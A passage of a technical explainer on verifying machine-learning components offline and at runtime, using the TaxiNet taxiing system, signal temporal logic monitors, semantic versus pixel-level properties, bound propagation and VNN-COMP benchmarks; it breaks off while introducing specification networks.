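# Verifying semantically meaningful properties of machine-learning components while they operate

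## Learned components, their operating context and runtime checks

A learned component is part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images and the language model in a program that books travel. The component's operating context is the rest of the system, the physical or digital environment, and the conditions in which the component runs, such as light, weather or the kind of request users send. People who depend on the system care about events in that context, such as whether the car kept its distance from a pedestrian or whether the program paid for a ticket without consent. They also want to know about these events while the system is running, when somebody can still act.

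Most of the vocabulary for such questions comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes systems mathematically and proves statements about them. Chip designers routinely use its tools, and software engineers use them to find bugs. These tools are poorly suited to learned components, for reasons that are easiest to see in a concrete system.

### TaxiNet

The research repeatedly uses the example of an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its learned component is a neural network called TaxiNet. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and returns two numbers: the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is its angle to that line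 in degrees. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that Boeing gave the researchers, in which the images come from a forward-facing camera on the right wing.

TaxiNet itself does not steer. Its two estimates go to a controller, an ordinary hand-written program, which turns them into a steering angle. A related system in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) shows how simple the controller can be. If p is the estimated offset from the centre line and θ the estimated heading error, the steering angle φ is

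φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

so the further the network places the aircraft to one side, the harder the controller steers to the other. The aircraft moves, the camera takes a picture from the new position, and the network estimates again. This is a closed loop: the system's outputs change the environment that it then senses. An estimate that is wrong by a metre moves the aircraft, and the next picture may be of a kind that the network handles worse. The loop can also repair the damage, if the next estimate is good.

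Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that the same position can produce many different images as the light and weather change or the camera malfunctions. The true position is the ground truth, meaning the actual state of the world, and the controller never receives it.

### The verification question

A specification states precisely what must hold, so that a system can be checked against it. "Stay near the line" is too vague to be one, and two teams can write quite different specifications for the same aircraft. In the study by Fremont and colleagues, Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Păsăreanu and colleagues used two limits from their industrial partner. Cross-track error could be at most 8 metres, beyond which the aircraft has left the taxiway, and heading error at most 35 degrees, beyond which it becomes hard to manoeuvre. *Scenario-based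 Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same limits. An aircraft 3 metres off the line violates Boeing's requirement but is within the 8-metre limit, so a claim that TaxiNet is safe is meaningless unless it names the specification.

With a specification in hand, the classical question of formal verification takes one line. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes it as

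E, M ⊨ P

and the symbol ⊨ reads "satisfies". M is a model of the thing under examination, E a model of its environment and P the property. If M is the code of a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system that calls it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, pose the same question with the letters S, E and Φ and describe the output of a verification tool: yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, an execution of the system that shows how the property fails. A "yes" covers every behaviour that the two models allow, including behaviours that nobody has ever observed, and it covers nothing outside them.

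For the taxiing aircraft, M could consist of the network, the controller and the physics of the aircraft. E would then be the taxiway, the daylight, the weather and anything else that affects the images, and P would be the property that the cross-track error never exceeds 8 metres. M could also be the network alone, but then P would have to be a property of the network, and it is much less obvious what that property should be.

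Training changes M first. In the traditional case M is a program in the language C or a circuit in a hardware description language, and the verifier's main job is to strip away irrelevant detail until the model is small enough to analyse. The weights of a trained network are just as exactly known. But they have no structure that a person can read and simplify, and Wing compares the result to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no programmer would ever write. She also argues that the question itself needs a new term, D, for the data:

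D, M ⊨ P

Here D covers both the data used to train and test the model and the unseen data it will have to work on. A traditional proof covers all inputs. An image network doesn't need that, because it is meant to work only on the kinds of input that occur in the real world. Somebody must therefore specify those kinds of input, and Wing sees a risk of circularity, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build M. She suggests either checking the specification of D separately with statistical tools or starting with a specification small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it. Both are still research proposals.

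The other difficulty is modelling the environment. Verification had its great successes on systems such as cache protocols and device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is sharp. There the verifier can let the modelled environment do more than the real one ever would, and any property that holds in the model also holds in reality. Seshia and colleagues explain why this approach fails for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and an overly permissive model yields so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. TaxiNet has the same problem. A model of E that permits any image will include images that no camera on any taxiway could take, and the network will fail on some of them. Restricting E to images already collected means the proof no longer covers conditions missing from that collection, which may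 include next winter's weather.

### Before use and during use

In offline verification, engineers prove before deployment that a model satisfies the specification on every input in a stated set. Runtime verification has a narrower scope. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A run may continue forever, but an observer can record only a finite initial part of it. This recorded sequence of states or observations is the trace, and the program that reads it and gives a verdict is the monitor.

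Offline verification checks whether the property permits every possible trace of the system, while the monitor checks whether it permits one particular trace. The second problem is much easier. For properties expressed as nondeterministic finite automata (simple state machines), Leucker and Schallhart note that the first problem, called inclusion, is PSPACE-complete, which in practice can mean enormous computations, whereas checking a single trace needs very little memory. The monitor also needs no model of the system, so it can check a black box, software whose source code is unavailable, or a network whose weights nobody understands.

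A runtime monitor checks only the execution it observes. If an aircraft taxis on Tuesday without violating P, that doesn't prove it will satisfy P on Wednesday, or even ten seconds later. The monitor also reports a violation only after it has occurred. Runtime verification in the narrow sense ends with that report, and making the system brake or hand over to a human is a separate engineering task. An offline proof applies to a model of the system, and the real system may behave slightly differently. Leucker and Schallhart therefore treat the two methods as complementary. A proof may depend on assumptions about the environment, and a monitor can check during operation whether they still hold.

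"Offline" has a second use in this literature. "Offline monitoring" means running a monitor over a recorded trace after execution, which does not involve proof over all inputs. "Online monitoring" means running the monitor on the trace as it grows.

### A monitor worked by hand

Specifications for running systems must describe behaviour over time, and temporal logic provides the notation. It combines predicates, which are true-or-false conditions such as "the aircraft is within 1.5 metres of the line", with operators that specify when a predicate must hold. "Always A" requires A at every moment, and "eventually B" requires B at some moment. "A until B" requires B at some moment and A at every moment before it; an example from Leucker and Schallhart is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function. Signal temporal logic, the variety most relevant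 to aircraft and cars, applies these operators to real-valued measurements and allows time limits on the operators.

A specification in this logic has both a truth value on a trace and a satisfaction margin, a number that measures how far the trace is from breaking it. The margin is positive if the trace satisfies the specification and negative if the trace breaks it. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) gives the rules for computing it. The predicate "distance at most 1.5 metres" has the margin 1.5 minus the distance. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. "Always" takes the smallest margin over its time window, because one bad moment is enough to break it, and "eventually" takes the largest, because one good moment is enough to satisfy it. For each moment at which B might hold, "A until B" takes the smaller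 of B's margin at that moment and A's smallest margin before it, and the formula's margin is the largest of these results. Papers on temporal logic call this number "robustness", which in machine learning usually means that small changes to an input do not change the output.

Suppose the camera takes one picture per second while the aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second, as in the taxiing simulation of *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). Five pictures give distances from the centre line of 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 metres. The monitor checks two specifications over these five steps, "always within 1.5 metres" and "eventually within 0.5 metres".

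While the trace is still growing, the final margin is unknown, but the monitor can bound it. Deshmukh and colleagues consider all possible values of every future measurement and record the lowest and highest margins that could still result. We assume here that no distance can exceed 8 metres, which keeps the bounds finite.

| Time | Distance | "Always within 1.5 m": possible margin | Verdict | "Eventually within 0.5 m": possible margin | Verdict |
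|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.2 m | −6.5 to 0.3 | inconclusive | −0.7 to 0.5 | inconclusive |
| 1 s | 0.9 m | −6.5 to 0.3 | inconclusive | −0.4 to 0.5 | inconclusive |
| 2 s | 0.4 m | −6.5 to 0.3 | inconclusive | 0.1 to 0.5 | true |
| 3 s | 1.1 m | −6.5 to 0.3 | inconclusive | 0.1 to 0.5 | true |
| 4 s | 1.8 m | −0.3 | false | 0.1 | true |

At 0 seconds the aircraft is 0.3 metres inside the 1.5-metre limit. The final "always" margin therefore cannot exceed 0.3, and it could fall as low as −6.5 if a later distance reached 8 metres. The next three readings don't change these bounds. Then the aircraft drifts to 1.8 metres, and the margin settles at −0.3. The other specification is satisfied at 2 seconds, when the distance is 0.4 metres, and it stays satisfied even if the aircraft drifts later.

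The verdict "inconclusive" keeps a monitor from answering too early. Leucker and Schallhart hold that a monitor must not answer "true" or "false" while some continuation of the trace could still lead to the other answer, and that it must answer as soon as no continuation could. A monitor with only two verdicts would have reported "true" for the first specification during four of the five seconds, which would have misled anyone who read it as an assurance. When a specification has no time limit, a monitor can never report "true" for "always", however long the aircraft behaves well, or "false" for "eventually".

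"Within 1.5 metres until within 0.5 metres" also becomes true at 2 seconds, with the same margin of 0.1. The drift at the end does not affect the result, but the order of the distances does. If the distances of 0.9 and 1.8 metres were swapped, the aircraft would leave the 1.5-metre band before it came within 0.5 metres of the line. The "until" formula would then be false with a margin of −0.3, while the plain "eventually" formula would still be true.

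Real specifications nest these operators. Fremont and colleagues started their simulated aircraft up to 8 metres off the line, where "always within 1.5 metres" would have failed at once, so they required instead that the aircraft come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Being more than 1.5 metres away at 6 seconds does not settle the verdict, but at 12 seconds it lets a monitor report false immediately. Early verdicts also shorten testing. Deshmukh and colleagues stopped simulations as soon as the outcome was certain, which cut simulation time by 10 to 20 per cent in most of their experiments and added less than 1 per cent overhead. *mstlo* (2026) presents a ready-made tool that can report early true-or-false verdicts, delayed verdicts or margin intervals like those in the table.

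This arithmetic assumed that the five distances were the true ones, which a simulator can supply. On a real taxiway, the monitor may have nothing better than TaxiNet's own estimates, which limits what it can determine.

### When the component keeps learning

A monitor is one way of working online, and another reason to work online is that M itself may change during operation. In the October 2017 revision of their 2016 paper, Seshia and colleagues list modelling systems that learn among the obstacles to verified AI, because such systems evolve as they meet new data and situations. They conclude that verification must either account for future changes in the learner or proceed incrementally, online, as the system changes.

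A proof that a network satisfies P applies only to its current weights, so it does not cover the network after an update changes them. To cover updates in advance, the verifier would have to prove P for every network that training could produce from any data that might arrive. This requires a model of the learning procedure and a specification of future data, which Wing found very hard to define. Checking each new version as it appears avoids this, but the check must be fast enough to keep pace with the learner.

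How far the argument applies depends on how often the component changes. It doesn't apply to a network whose weights stay fixed after deployment, and Seshia and colleagues say only that such a network is already challenging to model. TaxiNet is an intermediate case, because Fremont and colleagues retrained it in response to the failures they had found and then tested the new version in simulation again. This is incremental verification on the timescale of an engineering project.

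Verifying each new version also differs from monitoring a trace, because it means checking E, M ⊨ P again with a model of the new M. The monitor in the table contains no model of the network, so it would work unchanged after any number of updates, provided that its distances come from another instrument. If they come from TaxiNet, every update to the network also changes the monitor's input.

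## What makes a property semantically meaningful

Two possible claims about a network that labels photographs of traffic signs are that no pixel change below 2/255 alters the label of a particular photograph, and that the network recognises a stop sign in rain.

The pixel claim fits on one line. Let x be the photograph, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label:

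for every x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| < 2/255 for every i, then f(x′) = f(x)

A colour value usually has 256 possible levels, so a person would hardly notice a change of this size. A verifier can work with the formula directly because it contains only numbers and the network itself, and doesn't require a definition of a stop sign. For the same reason, the formula captures very little of the task. For example, a network that labels every picture "stop sign" satisfies it.

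The rain claim matters to everybody in the car, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula, because that would require defining the set of all images that show a stop sign in rain. Drops and streaks change many colour values by far more than 2/255, and every shower changes different ones. Defining the set of images that show a stop sign in dry weather is hardly easier. Seshia (2021) raises the same problem by asking "How do you specify 'a car'?" in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, a set of lecture slides.

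Training a network to withstand small pixel changes does not necessarily help it cope with rain. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 19,610 clear images of 14 kinds of traffic sign and tested them at five levels of rain. In the heaviest rain, a network with ordinary training labelled 57.9 per cent of the signs correctly, while one also trained on the most damaging pixel changes up to 8/255 labelled 54.0 per cent correctly. The best network, whose training images included rain-like effects produced by a separate learned model, reached 70.2 per cent. The four-point gap between the first two networks is small, but the pixel-change training gave no protection against heavy rain. The experiment compared training methods and did not prove a pixel bound for any of the networks.

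Haze shows the same mismatch, this time with formal verification. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here ε runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing visible but haze). If the haze is white, a density of 0.5 turns a black pixel mid-grey, a change of about 127 levels out of 255. For two networks that read speed-limit signs, the researchers computed the smallest pixel change and the thinnest haze that caused an error. On one image, the first network failed at a pixel change of 0.002 and the second at 0.006, so the second looks three times as robust. In haze the order reversed, with the first failing at a density of 0.623 and the second at 0.525. On another image, both failed at a pixel change of 0.002, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other. Because these images were selected, they show that the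 ranking can reverse but not how often it does.

*DeepCert* also shows that the gap between the two kinds of claim can be narrowed. It defines haze with a one-line formula, so a verifier can prove things about it. But the proof covers only haze of uniform density and a single colour, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze needs a much more complex model. Their results also include a case similar to the network that labels cows as stop signs. Two of their networks seemed almost immune to haze on one class of speed sign because both gave that label to a completely blank image.

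### System level and component level

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, classify the properties that researchers had tried to specify for neural networks. Their main division is between properties of the whole system and properties of the learned component. Their system-level example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera network detects an obstacle:

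always (car is moving ⇒ distance from car to obstacle > Δ)

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. Every term refers to something on the road. As Seshia points out in the slides, the formula contains neither the inputs nor the outputs of the network, so engineers could replace the network and keep the specification. Seshia and colleagues think it very hard, perhaps impossible, to specify formally a task that imitates human perception. For an engineered system such as the brake, they can write the specification precisely.

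The system-level property also determines which errors matter. Seshia shows two misclassifications by the same image network inside the braking system. Only one is a hazard, although an accuracy score would count them equally.

A team that has to train the network needs to know what the network itself should do, and the braking formula doesn't tell them. Component-level properties are meant to fill this gap. The most studied is perturbation robustness. The pixel claim is its local version, which concerns one fixed input. The global version covers all pairs of inputs:

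for all x₁, x₂: if distance(x₁, x₂) < β, then f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂)

An input-output relation has the form of an ordinary software specification, with a condition P on the input and a condition Q that must then hold:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

Monotonicity applies where the inputs have a natural order. If one loan applicant earns more than another and is otherwise identical, the network should not reject the richer applicant and accept the poorer one:

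for all x₁, x₂: if x₁ ≤ x₂, then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

The classification also covers semantic invariance, which requires the same output for all inputs that are equivalent for the task. For example, a car detector should give the same answer when the car is further left in the picture. Fairness properties limit the influence of sensitive attributes such as race. Distributional assumptions concern the data. Many theoretical guarantees about learning hold only if the inputs during operation come from the same distribution as the training data.

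A property's logical form is a poor guide to whether it is semantically meaningful. Individual fairness, which requires similar outputs for similar applicants, has almost the same formula as global robustness. The difference in meaning comes from what "similar" refers to. In a loan network, the entries of the input x are quantities such as income and debt, which a bank employee can discuss, whereas an entry in an image network might be the redness of a single pixel.

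Seshia and colleagues therefore propose measuring similarity in the world instead of in the image. Let s be a description of a scene, with its cars, pedestrians and road, and let R be the process that turns the scene into an image. They call the resulting property semantic robustness:

for all scenes s, s′: if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

For example, s could be a stop sign 20 metres ahead in drizzle and s′ the same sign in a downpour. The claim about rain can then be written as a formula, provided that someone can supply R and decide which scenes count as similar. A 2018 paper described the existing work on both problems as very preliminary. Graphics software can supply an R for simulated scenes, and Seshia reports using such a renderer to search for scenes that an object detector gets wrong. An R that reproduces real weather is harder to supply.

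The 2018 classification also sorts properties by how many runs an observer needs to see. The braking property is a trace property, so one recorded drive can show a violation. Monotonicity, semantic invariance and global robustness are hyperproperties, which relate two or more runs. For example, a loan program's log contains the decision on an applicant, but not the decision the same applicant would have received with a higher income. A monitor could obtain the second decision only by running the network again on an altered application.

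### Geometric, hyper- and domain-specific properties

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) classifies the properties of neural networks partly by whether they depend on what the data mean. Geometric properties, of which local robustness is the standard example, depend only on the position of the data in space. Hyper-properties, such as global robustness, require a guarantee for every input, including inputs far from the data. Domain-specific properties depend on the presumed meaning of the inputs and outputs.

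This account also explains why geometric properties became popular. For most tasks, nobody has a mathematical definition of the inputs the network will receive in use, so researchers substitute small regions around the training examples. The pixel bound is a poor substitute for a definition of "realistic image", but it is sometimes the only one available.

ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and the oldest benchmark for neural network verification, belongs to the domain-specific class. Its network takes five measurements of the user's aircraft and an intruder, including distance, angles and speeds, and returns one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead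 and moving towards the user's aircraft. In the 2018 terms, this is a component-level input-output relation in which P describes the intruder's position and Q excludes one piece of advice. It is still semantically meaningful because the inputs are physical quantities. In discussing robustness, Paterson and colleagues similarly point out that small input changes in ACAS Xu correspond to real changes in speed and course, whereas small pixel changes usually don't correspond to real changes.

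The two classifications don't correspond exactly. In the 2018 paper, judging a hyperproperty requires several runs, while Cordeiro and colleagues use the word for guarantees that extend to any input. Monotonicity in income relates pairs of runs, covers every possible applicant and depends on the meaning of "income", so it could belong to either their hyper-property class or their domain-specific one. The 2025 classification is more useful for judging whether a property is meaningful because, unlike the 2018 one, it takes meaning into account. However, it covers only the network, so it leaves out the braking property.

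Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the two levels the embedding gap. A program handles objects such as speeds and switches, and a network handles lists of numbers, so one function has to encode the objects and another has to decode the result. Even a simple encoding can cause problems. If 0.0 stands for "yes" and 1.0 for "no", verifiers commonly allow every number in between, including meaningless values such as 0.97. In ACAS Xu the encoding starts from measurements, but for a property about a road scene it also has to account for the lens and the rain, which makes it the same missing definition as R. Some researchers propose replacing that definition with a second trained network, called a specification network.

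### Contextual relevance

Safety engineers reached a similar position when setting criteria for verification evidence. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) require verification results to be contextually relevant. Contextual relevance is the extent to which tests and verified properties map to aspects of the system that matter in use. For a self-driving car, they consider robustness to changes in image contrast less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather. The University of York repeats the criterion in its practical guidance, *Verification of the learned model*.

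Ashmore and colleagues object to properties about small regions around an input because these properties give little indication of which real disturbances the system can tolerate, or which ones are likely. They also question the word "small", because it is difficult to tell whether two inputs are similar without knowing the context. Their survey found that the verification methods of the time supported contextual relevance poorly, and it listed the mapping from requirements to model features as an open problem.

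The criterion is a matter of degree, as the York example shows. Two years after ranking contrast below weather, Calinescu and Paterson helped build *DeepCert*, which treats contrast as a contextually relevant disturbance alongside haze and blur. The two positions are compatible because contrast can be more than a setting in image software, which means little to a driver. A scene with extreme differences in brightness can produce the same effect in a fixed-aperture camera, and the contrast value then describes a condition on the road. The choice of disturbance also affected which of the two most accurate networks in *DeepCert* performed better, with one ahead through most of the haze range and the other ahead under changes in contrast.

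### Three tests

A reader who meets a claim that somebody has verified a network can put three questions to it.

One test of whether a property is semantically meaningful is whether it is stated over states of the world. A quick check is to imagine replacing the camera with radar and the network with a different one. "The car keeps its distance from obstacles" would still make sense, but "no pixel change below 2/255 alters the label" would not. Property 3 of ACAS Xu passes this check because any replacement system would still have to deal with an intruder straight ahead.

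A property is semantically meaningful only if its truth affects the purpose of the system. If it could become false without making anyone who depends on the system worse off, it is at best a means to some other end. Correct classification fails this test in Seshia's example of a harmless misclassification.

One test of whether a property is semantically meaningful is whether a domain expert can dispute it, and therefore help correct it. An airport engineer can object that the 8-metre limit for the taxiing aircraft is too generous, but knowing about airports doesn't help anyone choose between pixel-perturbation bounds of 2/255 and 3/255.

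The properties below are illustrations, with invented thresholds.

| Example | Property that passes | Property that fails | What an expert could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Outside lane changes, every wheel stays between the lane markings | No pixel change below 2/255 moves the steering angle by more than 1 degree | Whether the car may cross a marking to avoid a cyclist |
| Tumour detection | The program flags every malignant tumour wider than 1 cm | Adding 1 per cent to every pixel value never changes the output | Whether 1 cm is small enough |
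| Loan fairness | A change in the applicant's race alone never changes the decision | Input vectors less than 0.01 apart always receive the same score | Whether the bank may still use the postcode |
| An agent's payment | The agent pays only after the user has agreed to the payee and the amount | The word "pay" never appears in the output before "yes" appears in the input | Whether a general permission from last month counts as agreement |

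Lane keeping clearly qualifies as semantically meaningful, but the other three examples need more care. For tumours, a semantically meaningful property concerns the tumour itself, which a biopsy may confirm only weeks later. Agreement between the program and the radiologist is easier to specify because the training data contain the radiologist's labels, but it concerns an opinion about the patient.

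Loan fairness does not fit neatly into the idea of a world state, because it compares a real applicant with an imagined one who differs only in race. Seshia and colleagues describe this as counterfactual fairness and list it alongside demographic parity, which requires that the probability of a given outcome not depend on the sensitive attribute. A program that ignores race may still approve two groups at different rates, for example because their incomes differ. It would then satisfy counterfactual fairness as worded in the table but violate demographic parity. Disagreements over which property to require are about justice and banking, and semantically meaningful properties tend to raise disagreements of this kind.

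In the payment example, the transfer leaves a clear record at the bank. Agreement is harder to verify, since a person may click "OK" without reading. A specification has to define what counts as agreement, and a text match on the word "yes" is a poor definition.

A property can be worth proving even if it fails the tests. Paterson and colleagues, for example, consider pixel bounds particularly useful for finding potential attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an image to mislead the network. Properties that pass may be very hard to define in terms of raw inputs, or to check at all.

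### Semantic correctness of a monitor

A meaningful specification is of little use at run time if the monitor gives wrong answers about it. Let s₀, …, sₜ be the true states of the world up to time t, and let o₀, …, oₜ be the observations that reach the monitor. The specification ω concerns the states, and the monitor M evaluates a corresponding specification φ on the observations. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, compare M with an ideal monitor G that reads the true states. M is semantically correct if

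M_φ(o₀, …, oₜ) = G_ω(s₀, …, sₜ) for every run and every time t

so the verdict on the observed trace always equals the verdict on the true trace. The authors wrote the definition for predicates that measure distances between embeddings, but nothing in it depends on that choice. Their monitors give only two verdicts. A monitor that can also answer "inconclusive" would have to do so at exactly the moments when the ideal monitor does.

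Suppose the monitor in the worked taxiing example reads TaxiNet's estimates, which are all correct except the last, which is 1.4 metres instead of 1.8. For "always within 1.5 metres", the monitor computes a final margin of 0.1 and reports that the specification holds, although the true margin is −0.3.

If the error of 0.4 metres occurs at the third reading instead, the estimate there is 0.8 metres rather than 0.4. The monitor's verdicts on "always within 1.5 metres" are then all correct, but its final verdict on "eventually within 0.5 metres" is "false", which is wrong because the aircraft did come that close. Semantic correctness therefore depends on both the monitor and the specification, and the estimator's average error doesn't determine it.

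The older theory of monitoring defines correctness differently. In *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023), a monitor is correct for a formula if it is sound, rejecting only when the property is violated, and complete, missing no violation. That theory relates the monitor to the events that the system actually produces. The taxiway monitor made no arithmetic errors but was still wrong about the aircraft. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) is closer to this problem and gives two results that carry verdicts over from a monitor with limited visibility to one with perfect information. Learned perception adds the further risk that a reading the monitor does receive is false.

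Equality on every run is a strict requirement, and a safety engineer may accept a weaker one. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) defines its predicates over distances, speeds and clearances, although its monitor receives only images. It requires a lower bound on the true satisfaction margin that is valid with a chosen probability. A positive bound supports the conclusion that the specification holds, but a negative bound is inconclusive, so the monitor can be overcautious without violating its guarantee.

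Nobody can test a monitor on every run, so Kapoor and colleagues estimate semantic correctness from samples. In 98.6 per cent of frames from a simulated driving task, their monitor correctly reported whether the car had reached a goal, but it detected only 83 per cent of the frames in which the car was at the goal. The reported figures imply that such frames made up about 5 per cent of the total, so a monitor that always answered "no" would have been correct about 95 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a weak measure when the event of interest is rare, as most accidents are.

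Outside a simulator, even the true trace has to be derived from measurements. For recordings of real robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues counted the robot as holding an object whenever the gripper's reading exceeded 0.5. A gripper that had closed on empty air could also meet this condition. The reference verdict in that experiment is therefore about the gripper's position rather than whether the robot is holding an object, which is the property people care about.

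## The case for proving the component before deployment

In the taxiing example, the aircraft was already 1.8 metres off the line when the monitor reported "false". Advocates of offline verification see this delay as the main weakness of monitoring. A proof is completed before anyone is exposed to the system and covers every input in a stated set, whereas testing before deployment covers only a finite number of inputs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) stress that a proof also holds for unseen data and corner cases.

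A failed proof is useful too, because engineers can study the counterexample it usually yields and retrain the network before release.

### The query and how a verifier answers it

Offline verifiers answer queries about the input-output relation of a network f. With Pre for the condition on the input, Post for the condition on the output and X for the set of inputs to cover, the verifier has to decide whether

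for all x in X: if Pre(x), then Post(f(x))

In Property 3 of ACAS Xu, for example, Pre describes the approaching intruder and Post rules out the advice "clear of conflict". Most tools search for a counterexample, an x that satisfies Pre but whose output violates Post. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it. A tool may also run out of time and return "unknown".

X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the tool can't try them one by one. It can instead push a whole interval of inputs through the network, a method called bound propagation. A small network is enough to show how this works. Many networks use the function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two such neurons:

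f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x)

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives an example in which x lies between −5 and 3 and the output must lie between −2 and 12.

| Input x | First neuron, ReLU(−2x) | Second neuron, ReLU(x) | Bounds on the output | Property proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 3 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 13 | no |
| −5 to −1 | 2 to 10 | 0 | 2 to 10 | yes |
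| −1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 | yes |

The attempt in the top row fails even though the property is true. The bound of 13 adds the first neuron's largest value, which needs x = −5, to the second neuron's largest value, which needs x = 3. No single x gives both, and the largest output the network can produce is 10. Splitting the input interval at −1 removes most of this overestimate, and the property can then be proved on each half and therefore on the whole interval. Because the computed bounds contain every true output, the method never proves a false property, though it can fail to prove a true one.

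Real tools use tighter bounds and choose their splits carefully. They can also split on the neurons. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0. Once the tool has fixed which of these each neuron does, the network is a linear function and the question is easy to answer. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons.

Good tools skip most combinations, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the decision problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

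Verifying ReLU networks is difficult because they can encode 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) then returns 0 if the values satisfy this clause and 1 if they break it. For each variable, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all these terms 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

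### Current scale

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical networks may be easier to verify. The best evidence of what tools attempt comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries in total. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks entered, but not how many queries the tools solved.

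| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Input values | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | The advice suits the position of the intruder | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| LinearizeNN | The taxiing controller stays close to a linear approximation | 203,000 | 4 | 60 |
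| MetaRoom | Small camera movements don't alter the label | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 |
| VGGNet16 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 queries let only a single pixel change, so the verifier has a very small set of inputs to cover. MetaRoom's property is semantically meaningful because a robot's camera does move, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The ViT networks use the transformer architecture, as language models do, but their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. These networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

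Ladner and colleagues also report results for α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries, and it failed to settle 5 per cent of them overall and 14 per cent for the worst network. That network labelled 85.4 per cent of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60.3 per cent that the label was correct and that no pixel change up to 2/255 would alter it. The images are tiny, and the property is the pixel bound, which has the limited relevance described in the previous section.

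Meaningful properties are harder to prove for text, as the safeNLP benchmark shows. One of its two networks is a small classifier that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A large language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, a vector of numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the embeddings of many rewordings. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings, or any rewording whose embedding lands outside the box.

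Verifiers also have bugs of their own. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes 3-SAT puzzles with known answers to catch unsound tools. Catching these bugs matters more as people start to write verifiers with AI coding tools. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months.

### Specification networks

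For a network that processes camera images and should brake at stop signs, Pre would have to be "the image shows a stop sign". Xie and colleagues remark that anyone who could write this condition in terms of pixels could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

They propose training a second network, the specification network g, to stand in for the condition. If f chooses the driving command, the property becomes

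for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

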